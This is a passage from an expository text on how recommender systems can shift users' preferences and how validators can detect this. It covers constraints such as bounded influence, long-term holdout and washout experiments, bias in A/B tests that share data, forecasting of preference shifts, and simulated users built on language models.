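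*Reflective endorsement* requires that the person, looking back at the end, would not have preferred an available alternative. Alone, it has the same weakness as final reward. Clip-heavy users who now prefer clips would look back and approve, and so would Bob once he had become a committed conspiracy theorist. The other constraints have to rule out these cases.

*Bounded influence* limits how far and how fast preferences may move from a baseline. Suppose the value of a clip would stay at 4 without either feed. The clip-heavy feed raises it to 8 by one point a month, so the monthly gaps from the baseline are 1, 2, 3 and 4, which total 10. The report-heavy feed lowers it to 3 by a quarter of a point a month, so its gaps total 2.5. If the designer allows a total of 5, only the report-heavy feed is acceptable. A second limit applies to the gap at each step. The right baseline depends on the setting.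 A system that does very little may be a sensible baseline for a feed, but Kanwal and Tran suggest that an educational system might have to meet the standard of a human tutor.

*Epistemic integrity* requires that the system not increase factual errors in the beliefs behind a person's preferences. In earlier research, Kanwal and Tran found that students' preferences about their education can rest on mistaken theories of learning, and that these preferences change when someone corrects the mistake. The constraint applies to matters of fact, not to moral disagreements.

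*Empowerment under uncertainty* applies when a person's preferences are unclear, conflict, or keep changing. The system should then keep the person's options open. For example, if it were unclear whether someone liked reports, a feed would keep offering good ones.

These constraints use information that the eight objectives leave out. Bob and Diana have identical numbers, so no rule based on the numbers alone can distinguish them. But conspiracy content makes Bob's beliefs less accurate, while a nudge to exercise need not mislead Diana about anything. Epistemic integrity therefore prohibits the influence on Bob and may allow the influence on Diana. It is less useful for judging the clip-heavy feed, which can change people's tastes without giving them false information.

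Constructive alignment still requires value judgments. A designer has to decide how to measure disagreement between layers, how much influence to allow and which baseline to use. For example, raising the allowance from 5 to 12 would bring the clip-heavy feed within the limit on total influence. Kanwal and Tran say that these choices reflect moral commitments and that their five constraints are not the only reasonable ones. They also acknowledge that limiting change from a baseline works badly when the baseline is harmful, as with addiction, where leaving someone alone may do nothing for their freedom. They call their formalism a sketch and report no tests of the constraints on people or in simulation.

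### What each kind of evidence assumes

Most validators will never write down one of the eight objectives, but their choice of data often comes close to one.

| Evidence | Whose judgment it reflects | Closest objective |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks or ratings during use | Users as they are at the time | Real-time reward |
| A survey after months of use | Users as the system leaves them | Final reward |
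| Preferences recorded before the first use, then kept fixed | Users as they were | Initial reward |
| Current preferences of similar people without the system | Users as they might have become | Natural shifts reward |

A company that tests its model on next week's logs is therefore choosing to judge by the preferences users have after its system has influenced them, even if it regards the test as purely technical. The clip company's claim that its users prefer clips is true of those users today, but it is misleading if the company presents it as a fact about what they wanted all along or as evidence that the feed has been good for them.

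Before seeing any results, a validator can state which preferences they will judge by. Otherwise a company can too easily look at the results and then find a principled reason to choose the preferences that favor it. The reason for the choice should also fit the purpose of the check. If the company claims to have discovered what people already wanted, their earlier preferences are the right test. If it claims that people are glad to have used the product, their later preferences also matter, as does how they came to have them.

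Reporting every column that the validator can fill in also helps, because some conclusions hold in all of them. In the constructed example, all three groups rank having no recommender second, so none of them considers it the worst option. All three would also consider the better recommender that raised every rating by a point an improvement. Where the columns disagree, as they do about the two feeds, the validator can report which groups favor which feed and leave the decision to people with the authority to make it. Those people might be the users, if they can see before they sign up how a feed is likely to change their tastes.

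## Running experiments on people the system has not shaped

The logs of a running system contain only people it has already reached. A validator who judges the system's model by what people wanted before the system reached them, or by what they would want without it, has to find people the system has not shaped or prevent it from shaping some people. The table lists four ways to do this, ordered from weakest to strongest evidence that a system changed people.

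| Design | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Measure people before their first contact | What they chose and wanted at the start | How they would have changed anyway |
| Randomize what people see | How they respond to items or feeds that the system did not pick for them | Changes that take longer than the test |
| Keep a random group off the system for months or years | The system's total effect on behavior | Whether people changed or only their screens did |
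| Give groups with different histories the same feed | What past exposure left behind | Changes that the shared feed itself causes |

A good experiment can combine all four. The company measures new users, randomly assigns them to feeds or to no feed, waits, and then gives everyone the same thing.

### Baselines, lotteries and holdouts

The validator records a baseline before people first open the app by offering them a fixed menu of reports and clips and asking about their goals. Nobody can collect this information later. But a baseline alone can't rule out ordinary drift as the cause of later changes.

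Showing people randomly chosen items gives a cleaner record of how they respond now, although Jadidinejad and colleagues doubt that users would tolerate a stream of irrelevant items. To find out whether a feed changed people, a validator must randomly assign them to feeds and keep them there for weeks.

Researchers ran such an experiment on X, formerly Twitter, in the summer of 2023 and published the results in *Nature* in February 2026. *The Political effects of X's feed algorithms* (LaStoria, 2026) explains that they did not need the company's cooperation because X let its users choose between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one. According to La Nación's *Algoritmo de X (antes Twitter) promueve contenido conservador*, they randomly assigned active American users to one of the two feeds for seven weeks and surveyed them before and after. The sample was the 4,965 people who completed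 every stage.

Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one increased engagement. It also moved some opinions in a conservative direction, including which policy issues people prioritized and how they saw the criminal investigations of Donald Trump. The researchers detected no effect on party identification or hostility toward the other side. The people who switched and those who stayed lived through the same news, so ordinary drift can't explain the difference. But the opinions that moved are a mixture of beliefs and preferences, and the survey can't show which changed first.

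Seven weeks is longer than most companies' tests. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities said that a typical test lasts between three days and three months. Most of them thought a longer test would seldom reverse the result. In a Netflix analysis of 200 tests, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95 percent of the time.

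The exceptions should worry a validator, because several of them involve the quality of what people see. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* gives the example of a search engine that gets worse. People search more at first because they can't find what they want, and later they leave. Facebook used a *holdout*, a group of users that a company keeps off a feature or system for a long time. Its randomly chosen members got a feed with fewer of the terms that lower the rank of clickbait and similar content. They were more active than everyone else by most measures after one month, but less active after two years. YouTube tested the opposite change by lowering the rank of "trashy" videos. Viewing time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and passed that of a holdout group.

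Effects can also grow without changing direction. At the music service Pandora, some effects of advertising after one year were more than double those at two months. Pandora's experiment ran for 21 months, long enough to check whether a company could estimate long-term effects without a long experiment, by comparing people in its ordinary logs. Several statistical methods for doing so gave biased estimates, some with the wrong sign. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (2024), a study of that experiment, says that many business experiments are too short, too small and too narrow in what they vary to detect small effects.

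These long experiments measured activity, viewing and revenue, but someone who spends less time on a site may be annoyed and still have the same tastes as before. The published record is also selective. Sigerson and colleagues note that companies tend to stop tests early when the effects are very large and to reserve long holdouts for their most important changes, so there is little long-run evidence about versions that looked obviously bad.

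Another limitation of a holdout is that the product keeps changing during the experiment. After a year, the difference between the holdout group and everyone else reflects the whole sequence of versions. A validator can learn from it what the product has done to people, but little about the effect of any single version.

### The step that isolates lasting change

While two groups have different feeds, their choices differ partly because their options do. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang faced the same problem at Google when they wanted to measure what people learn from search ads (*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, 2015). People who see poor ads may learn to ignore ads altogether ("ads blindness"), and good ads can make them more willing to click ("ads sightedness"). The researchers could have shown one group more ads for several months and counted clicks, but showing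 more ads also changes clicks immediately. This immediate effect is often much larger than the learned effect, and it shifts with the seasons and with other updates. They found it basically impossible to remove with a statistical model.

They solved the problem by showing both groups the same version for a period before the test and again for a period after it. The first period confirms that the groups behave alike to begin with. Then one group gets the new version, usually for about three months. Because everyone sees the same version in the final period, any remaining difference between the groups must come from what they saw earlier.

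A little notation makes the logic clearer. Let Y(F, h) be the average behavior of people who now see feed F and have history h. If one group has used feed B and the other feed A, the difference during the test is

Y(B, b) − Y(A, a) = [Y(B, b) − Y(A, b)] + [Y(A, b) − Y(A, a)].

The first bracket is the effect of the present feed on people with the same history, and the second is the effect of the history on people with the same present feed. An ordinary test measures only their sum. In the final period everyone is on feed A, so only the second bracket remains.

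With this design, researchers can't measure lasting change until the test is over. Hohnhold and colleagues therefore added another group. Google identified users by cookies, small files that a site stores in a browser. Each day, the researchers randomly chose a new set of cookies that normally got the old version and gave them the new version for that day only. They compared this group with people who had been getting the new version all along. Both groups saw the same ads that day, so the researchers could track what users had learned while the test was still running.

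This daily comparison measures Y(B, b) − Y(B, a), which may differ from the second bracket. If feed B offers hardly any reports, someone who has lost the taste for reading and someone who hasn't will both choose mostly clips, so the change in taste will barely show. A validator should therefore test people on a feed with plenty of both reports and clips.

In ten of these studies, people's willingness to click moved toward a new level roughly exponentially, quickly at first and then more slowly. In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) attribute this change to the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked, including the ads' relevance and the quality of the pages they linked to. In response, Google changed its ad auction and cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years.

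How long an experiment should run depends partly on how quickly the effect grows. Participants in the 2026 workshop said that on social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily use takes about a month to reach half its final size. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, a two-week test would capture about 29 percent of it and a three-month test about 88 percent. Nobody at the workshop measured changes in taste, which may be slower or faster.

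The Google studies are good evidence that exposure changes people in ways that last after it ends. Hohnhold and colleagues also checked for errors in their setup, for instance by confirming that larger doses had larger effects. But the measurements are averages over whole groups, and what people learned was probably a belief about whether ads on Google are worth clicking, which can change without changing what they want to buy.

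Other researchers have looked for a simpler method. *Novelty and Primacy*, a 2021 paper that draws on Microsoft experiments, estimates learning from an ordinary test without the extra groups. The paper acknowledges that this makes the estimate more vulnerable to other changes over time, such as the seasons.

### A constructed example: eight weeks apart, then the same feed

Suppose an app company randomly assigns new users to a clip-heavy or a report-heavy feed for eight weeks. Everyone then gets a neutral feed that shows equal numbers of clips and reports in random order, regardless of what each person did before.

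| | After the clip-heavy feed | After the report-heavy feed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last week on their own feeds | 90% clips | 30% clips | 60 points |
| First week on the neutral feed | 62% clips | 41% clips | 21 points |
| Four weeks later | 50% clips | 41% clips | 9 points |

The gap shrinks by 39 points as soon as everyone has the same options, so most of it came from what the feeds offered. Another 12 points fade over the next four weeks, as the effects of a habit or a passing mood might. The last 9 points, or 43 percent of the initial gap on the neutral feed, remain at the end.

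"Lasting" here means only that the gap was still there after four weeks. If it keeps shrinking at the same proportional rate, it will halve about every 3.3 weeks and be down to 3.9 points after another four. If the remaining 9 points are permanent, the gap will still be 9 points then. The two measurements in the table fit both possibilities, so the validator needs at least one later measurement to distinguish them.

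The experiment also tests the clip company's model. Applied to the company's logs, the two-option formula values a clip at 2.20 more than a report. The same users' choices in their first week on the neutral feed give a difference of 0.49, which falls to zero four weeks later. Among people who never used the company's feed, the difference is −0.36. The model therefore overstates how much the company's own users like clips, and it gets the sign wrong for the other group.

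The 9-point gap is between people who had used two different feeds, so the company needs a third group to tell how much of the gap each feed caused. Suppose it kept some people off both feeds, and they choose clips 41 percent of the time on the neutral feed. Then the clip-heavy feed accounts for the whole gap. If they choose clips 45 percent of the time, the clip-heavy feed has added 5 points and the report-heavy feed has taken away 4.

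### How many people it takes

Effects of 5 points are easy to miss. The usual standard is a test with 80 percent power at a 5 percent significance level. Such a test finds a real difference of the expected size four times in five, and it raises a false alarm one time in twenty when there is no difference. If each person makes one choice and the true shares are 40 and 45 percent, the number of people needed in each group is

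n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 0.05² ≈ 1,530.

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent significance level for a two-sided test, which looks for a difference in either direction, and the 0.84 comes from the 80 percent power. The middle term is the variance of single choices, and the last is the square of the difference. Because the difference is squared, detecting a small one requires a large sample. Telling 40 percent from 42 percent takes about 9,500 people per group.

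Recording several choices per person reduces the number of people needed, but the reduction is limited because a person's choices resemble one another. If each person makes m choices and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the number of people needed falls from n to n × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]/m. With 20 choices each and a correlation of 0.3, the company needs about 510 people per group. An analyst who treated every choice as coming from a different person would recruit only 77 per group, which is far too few.

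Studying subgroups raises the required sample size again. If the validator is worried about a vulnerable 2 percent of users and wants to detect a 5-point effect among them alone, a random sample needs about 76,500 people per group to include 1,530 of them. Recruiting such users directly would be cheaper, if the company can recognize them.

People who ignore their assignment also weaken the test. In the X experiment, more than 85 percent of participants said they had kept to the feed they were given. If 15 percent of one group used the other group's feed, a true difference of 5 points would appear as 4.25, and the company would need about 2,110 people per group to detect it.

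### When both arms learn from the same data

Random assignment does not guarantee a fair comparison between two recommenders that keep learning from the same data. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2023) describes a platform with short and long videos that ranks them by predicting how likely people are to finish each one and how long they will stay. In the test, the ranking for one group gives more weight to staying time, so that group sees more long videos. Its records help train the prediction models used for both groups, which changes what the other group sees too.

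In *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call the resulting error *symbiosis bias* because each algorithm learns partly from data that its competitor produced. Once the company picks a winner, that algorithm will learn only from its own users, so ordinary users will never experience the mixture.

Their mathematical model shows how badly this can mislead. In the model, a recommender's success depends on its own quality and on how useful its training data are. Suppose feed A is the current one and feed B shows people more new items. In this invented example, B gets 2 fewer clicks per 100 visits because some of the new items are poor. But if everyone used B, its richer data would improve recommendations by 5 more clicks per 100 visits than A's data would, so moving everyone to B would gain 3 clicks. The table assumes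 that half the users get each feed and that B's data would help A's model as much as B's model.

| Design | Estimated effect of B | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone switches (the true effect) | +3 | B learns from everyone |
| Ordinary test with pooled data | −2 | Both arms benefit equally from B's data |
| Each arm learns only from its own users | +0.5 | B learns from half as many people |
| Clusters of similar users get the same feed | +2 | Only 20 percent of the learning crosses between clusters |

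An ordinary test would reject the better feed. In the third row, a *data-diverted* experiment, each arm's model trains only on that arm's users. This design gets the sign right but understates the benefit, because having less data makes both models worse and hurts B more. When the arms differ in size, the smaller one is at a further disadvantage. Brennan and colleagues describe a remedy, which is to compare two arms of equal size and leave everyone else out of the analysis. A stricter design also splits the items between the arms, which removes more of the shared learning but leaves both feeds with less to recommend.

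In Brennan and colleagues' simulation of 100 users and 1,000 items, all three alternatives reduced the bias. Splitting both users and items worked best in the setting they highlight, and clusters worked least well. In the worst cases, the ordinary test overstated how often people took up recommendations by nearly a factor of ten.

They also looked for the bias in a real recommender with millions of users. A quarter of the traffic, assigned by country, got a version that promoted recently published content. People in the other countries also watched more recent content during the test, and the increase was larger where their viewing overlapped more with that of the treated countries. Data leaking from one arm to the other would produce this pattern. The evidence is a correlation across countries, and similar countries might have changed together for other reasons, but the treated countries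 showed almost no such pattern.

Pooling data also causes a problem for validation. If the shared model learns from clip-heavy users to recommend more clips, it will start recommending more of them to the comparison group too. The two groups' histories will then be more similar than the company intended, and the common test period will understate how much the clip-heavy feed can change people. The company should train a separate model for each group throughout the weeks of exposure. It should also switch off learning and personalization on the neutral feed, because otherwise that feed would soon adapt to each group's past.

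Separate training takes a lot of resources, and *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) describes full isolation as often infeasible. Si proposes keeping the pooled data but weighting each record by how likely it is to have come from a given arm. If the arms are the same size and four-fifths of the records of long videos come from arm B, every long-video record counts 1.6 times in training B's model and 0.4 times in training A's. This method uses more of the data than separate training does, and it reduced bias in Si's simulations. Brennan and colleagues object that the probabilities may be hard to estimate in practice.

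### Where these experiments go wrong

*Spillover between users* makes the groups more alike. People send clips to friends who are supposed to be off the feed. If this raises the share of clips from 40 to 43 percent in the comparison group, a true effect of 5 points looks like 2. Assigning whole households, schools or countries to the same feed reduces spillover, but the estimate is less precise because there are fewer independent units to compare. No assignment of users can capture how the people who make the content respond. If a clip-heavy feed for everyone would lead writers to give up on reports, a test on a small share of users won't show it.

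*Dropout* can look like a change in taste. Suppose 1,000 people start on the clip-heavy feed and choose clips 40 percent of the time. Two hundred keen readers, who choose clips only 10 percent of the time, get fed up and leave. The other 800 now choose clips 47.5 percent of the time, although nobody's taste has changed. With a baseline for each person, the validator can see that the people who left were readers. Better still, the validator can pay everyone, including those who left, to come back for the final test. A short test also tends to include too many heavy users, as Sigerson and colleagues note, because people who don't open the app during the test never enter it.

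*Earlier exposure* is harder to deal with, because nearly all adults have used a recommender. In the X experiment, 76 percent of participants were already on the algorithmic feed when it began. Switching them to the chronological feed had no effect comparable to that of switching others to the algorithmic feed. The researchers' explanation is that the algorithmic feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the switch. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, so they continued to see those activists' posts.

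Removing an algorithm is therefore a risky way to test whether it has influenced people. We Demain's *Algorithme de X* contrasts the X results with a large study of Facebook during the 2020 American election, in which replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one had no measurable effect on political attitudes. But that study also took the algorithm away from people who had been using it, so its result fits the X experiment's finding for the same kind of switch and doesn't show that the algorithm had never influenced anyone.

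The same asymmetry can appear outside politics. Lin (2024) describes an experiment that asked some people without an ad blocker to install one and some people with one to remove it. After the experiment, both groups were more likely than their comparison groups to keep the change, but the effect was larger for those who had tried the blocker for the first time. Inertia alone should have had about the same effect on both groups. An experiment that tests a change in only one direction may therefore miss much of the effect of exposure.

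In a country where it is about to launch, a company can recruit people who have not yet used its feed. They will still have used similar products, so the 40 percent baseline describes people who are new to this feed but not to feeds in general. The validator can ask about past use and check whether the result differs between heavy and light users of similar apps.

*The neutral feed also shapes people.* In the constructed example, the first group fell from 62 to 50 percent clips during four weeks in which half of what it saw was reports. Its users may have been returning to their old tastes, or the neutral feed may have been shifting their tastes toward reports. The other group's steady 41 percent rules out a general trend, but it doesn't rule out either of these explanations. To tell them apart, the company could randomly choose some of the clip-heavy users to spend the four weeks without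 any feed and then take one test on the balanced menu. If they also choose clips 50 percent of the time, their taste for clips faded on its own. If they still choose clips 62 percent of the time, the neutral feed caused the decline, and the lasting effect of the clip-heavy feed is 21 points rather than 9.

More data can't solve the problem of consent, because the experiment is most informative when it changes people. In the X study, the researchers paid participants to keep to their assigned feed and had approval from the ethics board of the University of St. Gallen. A company that tests a feed on its own customers should meet at least that standard if it suspects that the feed can alter their tastes. It can tell people beforehand that the feed may change what they enjoy, without saying in which direction, since knowing the direction could affect their choices. People who agree may be less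 wary of influence than those who refuse, so the result may not hold for everyone.

The company can also decide in advance when to stop an experiment. *Novelty and Primacy* reports stopping one midway because it was likely to leave users dissatisfied. If the company stops a clip-heavy feed early, it can still follow that feed's users through the common test period, which is the only way to find out whether they have recovered. Keeping people *off* a system can also harm them when the system is good for them, and Sigerson and colleagues give this as one reason long holdouts are rare. A company can limit that harm by keeping the group small, but the sample-size formula sets a minimum size. With 1,530 people, the company could detect a change of 5 points in the group as a whole, but it would probably miss a much larger change that affected only a few of them.

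## Forecasting preference shifts before release

An experiment cannot show that a feed changes people until the feed has changed some of them. Carroll and colleagues (2022) propose forecasting the change before a new recommender reaches anyone. A model learns from past logs how people's preferences shift, then simulates how those preferences would shift under the new recommender. The designers compare the simulated shifts with shifts they consider safe. So far, Carroll and colleagues have tested the method only on simulated users.

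### Learning preferences nobody can observe

Because a log doesn't record preferences, the method needs a *choice model*, an assumption about how preferences produce choices. The one in the paper extends the two-option formula by counting how much of the screen each kind of item fills:

P(x) ∝ (share of x on the screen) · e^(β · value of x).

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and β measures how consistently people pick what they value. This assumption can greatly change the estimated values. Suppose a feed's screens are 90 percent clips and its users pick clips 90 percent of the time. The plain two-option formula gives a clip a value 2.20 higher than a report's. The extended formula gives them equal values, because people picking at random would also pick clips 90 percent of the time.

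A neural network then uses the history of what someone saw and picked to estimate a probability distribution over the person's next preferences. The choice model converts this distribution into probabilities for the next pick, and training adjusts the network to make the logged picks as likely as possible. The network is never given the person's true preferences, but it predicts picks better if it tracks how preferences change.

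To forecast the effect of a new policy, the program estimates a user's current preferences from the log, has the new policy fill a screen, and simulates the user's pick. It adds the screen and the pick to the user's history, estimates the preferences again, and repeats the process. Each simulated future depends partly on chance, so the program runs many of them and averages the results.

### Scoring a shift

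Carroll and colleagues compare the forecast with a safe development using the formula

D = Σ E[x_t · u_t(π) − x_t · u_t(safe)].

x_t is the item the person picks at step t under the new policy π. The person's preferences at that step are u_t(π) under the new policy and u_t(safe) under the safe development. Each product is the item's value according to one of these sets of preferences, E averages over the simulated futures, and Σ adds up the steps. Both products use the same items, so D measures how much more people value what they pick than they would have if their preferences had changed only in safe ways.

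In the constructed example, the preferences of people with no recommender can serve as the safe preferences. Users of the clip-heavy feed value an average item on it at 7.4, and people with no recommender value the same item at 4.2, so the feed scores 3.2 per session. For the report-heavy feed, the two values are 5.8 and 5.4, so it scores 0.4. Carroll and colleagues treat a high score as a reason to investigate, since no list of safe shifts is complete and a harmless policy may score high.

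A low score can also mislead. Suppose someone picks equal numbers of reports and clips, and their ratings change from 6 for reports and 4 for clips to 4 for reports and 6 for clips. The loss on reports cancels the gain on clips, so D is zero even though the person's taste has flipped. The score also depends on a common rating scale. Halving the clip-heavy users' ratings, as in the earlier example, would lower their feed's score from 3.2 to −0.5. The paper allows for other measures, so a validator could instead add up the absolute changes in the two ratings, which gives 8 for the clip-heavy feed, 2 for the report-heavy feed and 4 for the person whose taste flipped.

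### Which shifts count as safe

The simplest baseline is people's *initial preferences*, with the score counting any departure from them. Carroll and colleagues call this "very crude", and a recommender that only minimized this score could cause the lock-in described earlier.

The paper's other candidate is *natural preference shifts*. Ideally, these would be the changes people would go through if they could see everything available and choose freely. Nobody has data on such people, so the paper uses the changes that would occur under a recommender that shows items at random, which at least has no goal that changing people would serve.

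Random recommendations can still change preferences, however. When Curmei and colleagues simulated people who come to like whatever they see, random recommendations pulled their preferences toward the middle. On the earlier scale from −1 (a pure taste for reports) to +1 (a pure taste for clips), a keen reader might start at −0.8 and move a tenth of the way toward each item she sees. After ten random items, half of them clips on average, she would be at about −0.28. After ten reports, she would be at −0.93. At that point, another report would add 0.65 to the score of a reports-only feed if the baseline is natural shifts, but only 0.13 if it is her initial preferences. Under the natural-shifts baseline, the feed would be penalized mostly for not weakening her taste for reports.

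A random feed also depends on the catalogue. If nine-tenths of an app's items are clips, random selection produces a clip-heavy feed, and much of that feed's influence would count as natural under this baseline. Neither baseline accounts for changes that users welcome. Ashton and Franklin raise this objection on the grounds that people have preferences about their own preferences.

Carroll and colleagues hedge by using both baselines to train a *penalized* recommender, which maximizes

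engagement − ν₁ · D(initial) − ν₂ · D(natural).

The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set the size of the penalties. If both are one-third, the objective is the average value of the same items under the person's current, initial and natural preferences. If the initial and natural preferences in the constructed example are both the tastes of people with no recommender, the clip-heavy feed averages (7.4 + 4.2 + 4.2)/3, or about 5.3, and the report-heavy feed about 5.5. The penalized objective therefore narrowly favors the report-heavy feed, although engagement alone would favor the clip-heavy one.

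### The simulated experiment

To check the forecasts, Carroll and colleagues needed users whose true preferences they knew. They represented users' tastes and items as directions on a circle, so that a user values an item more the closer its direction is to their taste. They adapted the rule for how tastes change from a 2021 economic theory by Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues, in which people choose their preferences. In the adapted version, users expect future feeds to resemble the current one and drift toward tastes that such feeds would satisfy. Curmei and colleagues object that Carroll and colleagues' paper never discusses whether this theory applies to recommenders.

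Users' tastes started near 130 degrees. The researchers made people with tastes around 270 degrees choose more consistently than others, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving people's tastes there. With random recommendations, tastes remained fairly spread out and drifted the other way, toward 80 degrees. A recommender trained for long-term engagement moved users' tastes into a narrow region far from where they had started. A short-horizon recommender, trained only for the next choice, had a similar but weaker effect.

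The table shows totals averaged over 1,000 simulated users. The first three columns show the same picks scored by different preferences. The published sums differ slightly from the sums of the rounded entries.

| Recommender | Current preferences (engagement) | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
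| Short-horizon, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

On the sum of the three scores, the unpenalized long-horizon recommender did 35 percent worse than the short-horizon one, which did 40 percent worse than the penalized long-horizon one. The order of the two unpenalized systems is fairly robust, since it would reverse only if engagement counted about three times as much as each of the other scores. The 40 percent difference is less surprising, because the penalized system was trained on the same three scores. That system also got 30 percent less engagement than the unpenalized long-horizon one, a larger drop than the paper's phrase "slightly lower engagement" suggests.

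All these figures rely on the true rules of the simulated users, which a company would never have. The researchers therefore also trained a forecasting model on 7,500 logs of ten choices each and tested it on 2,500 others. It estimated the users' next preferences almost as well as a calculation that used the true rules. It also predicted well how tastes would drift under random recommendations, although no log came from a purely random recommender. This test was fairly easy, because half of the logs came from a recommender that behaved like the random one 80 percent of the time.

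The forecasts were much worse for the recommender that mattered most, an unpenalized long-horizon system trained on simulated users from the forecasting model. The model estimated its sum at 7.17, but the true figure was 3.36. The model also estimated that its picks were worth +1.48 when judged by natural preferences, while their true value was −1.83. The model still ranked the penalized systems well above the unpenalized ones, so it was useful for comparing them. But a validator who approved any recommender with an estimated sum above 5 would have approved this one.

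Carroll and colleagues also tested the forecasting model with a choice model that had incorrect values of β for people with different tastes. The forecasting model's estimates stayed close to the best possible ones, though larger errors in β made them worse. Wrong choice models also predicted held-out choices less accurately, so a company could compare several choice models this way and keep the one that predicts best.

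This test covered only one kind of mistake, since the formula itself was still right. Barlacchi and colleagues cite earlier simulations in which replacing one model of choice with another significantly changed the predicted diversity. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a model can also predict choices well and still get preferences wrong, because different preferences can produce the same choices. In the formula above, doubling β has the same effect as doubling every value. If months on a feed made people choose more consistently, the model could record this as a stronger taste.

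### How the circle can return

The forecasting model learns from people whom earlier systems have already shaped. If the old feed has pushed many users to an extreme, a forecast that starts from today's preferences may show little change under the new feed. Carroll and colleagues suggest using a person's later choices to estimate their preferences at the start of the log, then simulating the new policy from that point. These estimates were somewhat less accurate in their tests, and they can't cover preferences from before the log begins.

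The model must also predict the effects of policies nobody has used. Suppose users whose past feeds were 30, 40 and 50 percent clips later chose clips 38, 40 and 42 percent of the time from a balanced menu. A straight line through these figures predicts 50 percent for a feed with 90 percent clips. But if a habit forms once clips make up more than two-thirds of a feed, the true figure could be far higher. The old logs, including any held out for testing, would look the same either way, because no past feed had that many clips. Carroll and colleagues hope that real logs will come from many different policies, which would leave fewer such gaps.

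In logs, stable differences between people can also look like changes in preference. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* traces this problem in economics to work by James Heckman in 1981. Suppose half of an app's users have an 80 percent chance of choosing a clip over a report each time, the other half have a 20 percent chance, and these chances never change. Across all users, people choose a clip 68 percent of the time after a clip but only 32 percent of the time after a report. A model that ignored the difference between the two groups would attribute this gap to watching clips, as if each clip made people want another. It would then wrongly forecast that a clip-heavy feed would shift these users' preferences.

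A forecast that was correct when made can become wrong if the recommender keeps learning, as it seems to have done after the celebrity campaign in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*. A forecast that simulates one fixed policy leaves out these updates. To include them, the validator would have to simulate the retraining too, and each simulated round would add to the error.

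Small preference shifts can also add up undetected if a company resets the baseline before each release. Suppose it treats people's preferences just before a release as the safe ones and approves any release that scores below 0.5 per session. A release that raised the value of a clip by half a point and lowered the value of a report by half a point would pass as long as people still picked some reports. Eight such releases would turn people who rate reports 6 and clips 4 into people who rate them 2 and 8, and all eight would pass. The company can prevent this by also scoring every release against the original baseline.

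### Language models as simulated users

More recent simulators replace the mathematical user with a language model that plays a person. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) built about 24,000 such users from Amazon shopping histories. In each of 15 rounds, every user picked one of five recommended products, and the recommender then retrained on the picks. Every five rounds, the language model rewrote the description of each user's tastes.

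For office products, the average overlap between two simulated users' recommendations reached 0.22 with one conventional recommender and only 0.06 with one that generates items as sequences of codes. But the instructions for rewriting a user's tastes kept the original description as an anchor, so the researchers' design partly determined how far tastes could move. Yang and colleagues ran each setup once and did not calibrate the simulated users against real behavior. They therefore present the results as comparisons between recommenders, not as estimates of what would happen to real shoppers.

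Other researchers check their simulated users against real people. *Temporal-Aware User Behaviour Simulation with Large Language Models for Recommender Systems* (Wanyan, Hettiachchi and Ma, 2025) reports that updating each user's profile over time brings simulated behavior closer to actual behavior. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (Bougie, Marconi and colleagues, 2026) repeats 55 past A/B tests from a food recommendation platform, using simulated users with daily schedules, moods and budgets. The simulation used only information the company had before each test. Its predictions of how many pages people would visit correlated more closely with the real results than the rival simulators' predictions did.

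Bougie and colleagues also used the simulator to choose settings for a live recommender. Average satisfaction was 4.24 with these settings, compared with 3.82 with the existing ones and 3.86 with settings chosen by a standard accuracy measure. This is good evidence that simulated users can forecast engagement, but it is little evidence of whether they can forecast preference shifts. The researchers warn that their simulated situations may miss abrupt changes in preferences.

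*PRISM-X* (2026) compares simulated users with the individuals they simulate. After participants ranked four chat models, GPT-4o simulated each participant using their demographics and their own description of their values. In one version, it ranked the conversations the participant had held. In a harder version, it held its own conversations with the four models before ranking them. Comparing these rankings with the participant's can test whether the simulation matches that person's judgment, but not whether its rankings would change when the person's would.

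A simulated user's tastes may also depend on details that should not affect them. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) examines simulators that describe a user's tastes and activity level separately. The paper identifies cases in which activity level affects what the simulated user prefers, although the simulators' designers assume it affects only how long the user browses. A validator who simulated heavier use of a feed could mistake this error for a preference shift.

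*Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026) sets a more suitable standard, which requires a faithful simulator to match both the distribution of people's behavior and their causal responses. The eight-week experiment with two feeds could test whether a simulator meets it. Before the experiment began, the validator would record the share of clips the simulator expected each group to choose at the end of the neutral period. In that example, the groups finished at 50 and 41 percent. A simulator that had predicted 43 and 41 percent would have captured only 2 of the 9 points of lasting difference, even if it had predicted every click on the clip-heavy feed.

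## Stopping a system from steering what it learns about people

A company can forecast that a new feed would change people's tastes, but the feed may still score higher by changing them. Two proposals are meant to remove that reward. In one, the system learns what people would have wanted without its influence. In the other, its score excludes any gain from changing people. Researchers have tested both only in small simulations.

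### Choosing which parent to ask

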